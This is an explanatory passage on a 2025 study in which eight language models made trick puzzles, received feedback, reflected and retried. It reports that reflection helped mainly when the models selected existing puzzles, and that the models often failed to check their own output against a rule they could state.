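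Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) found in *Illusions of reflection* that a model can know a rule and still fail to apply it. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to produce puzzles like the bat and ball problem. Each puzzle needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not come from a published test. The models had to invent the puzzles in half of the sessions and find existing trick questions in the other half. Three language models judged the results. The eight models then learned which of their puzzles had failed, explained in writing what had gone wrong, and tried again.

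The share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%. Much of that gain could come from the second attempt alone. If each failed puzzle had simply had the original 23% chance of succeeding on the retry, the total would have been:

0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.41

The same rough calculation gives 31% for invented puzzles and 49% for existing ones, while the models reached 28% and 60% respectively. Reflection therefore seems to have helped only when the models were choosing from existing material. Failed retries failed in the same way as before 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from the mix of failures.

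Weatherhead and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini proposed the puzzle about lily pads that double every day, one of the best-known items in the published tests. Its justification was that the puzzle was widely shared but not part of those tests. After being told that the puzzle had failed, the model gave the same justification and proposed it again.

The experiment is only an indirect test of self-assessment, because the models didn't have to find their own failures. The language models' verdicts also agreed only moderately with human judges' (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and newer models may do better. But although the models could list the published puzzles when asked and state the rule against copying, they often failed to check their own puzzle against the list, a step that self-assessment by inference would need.
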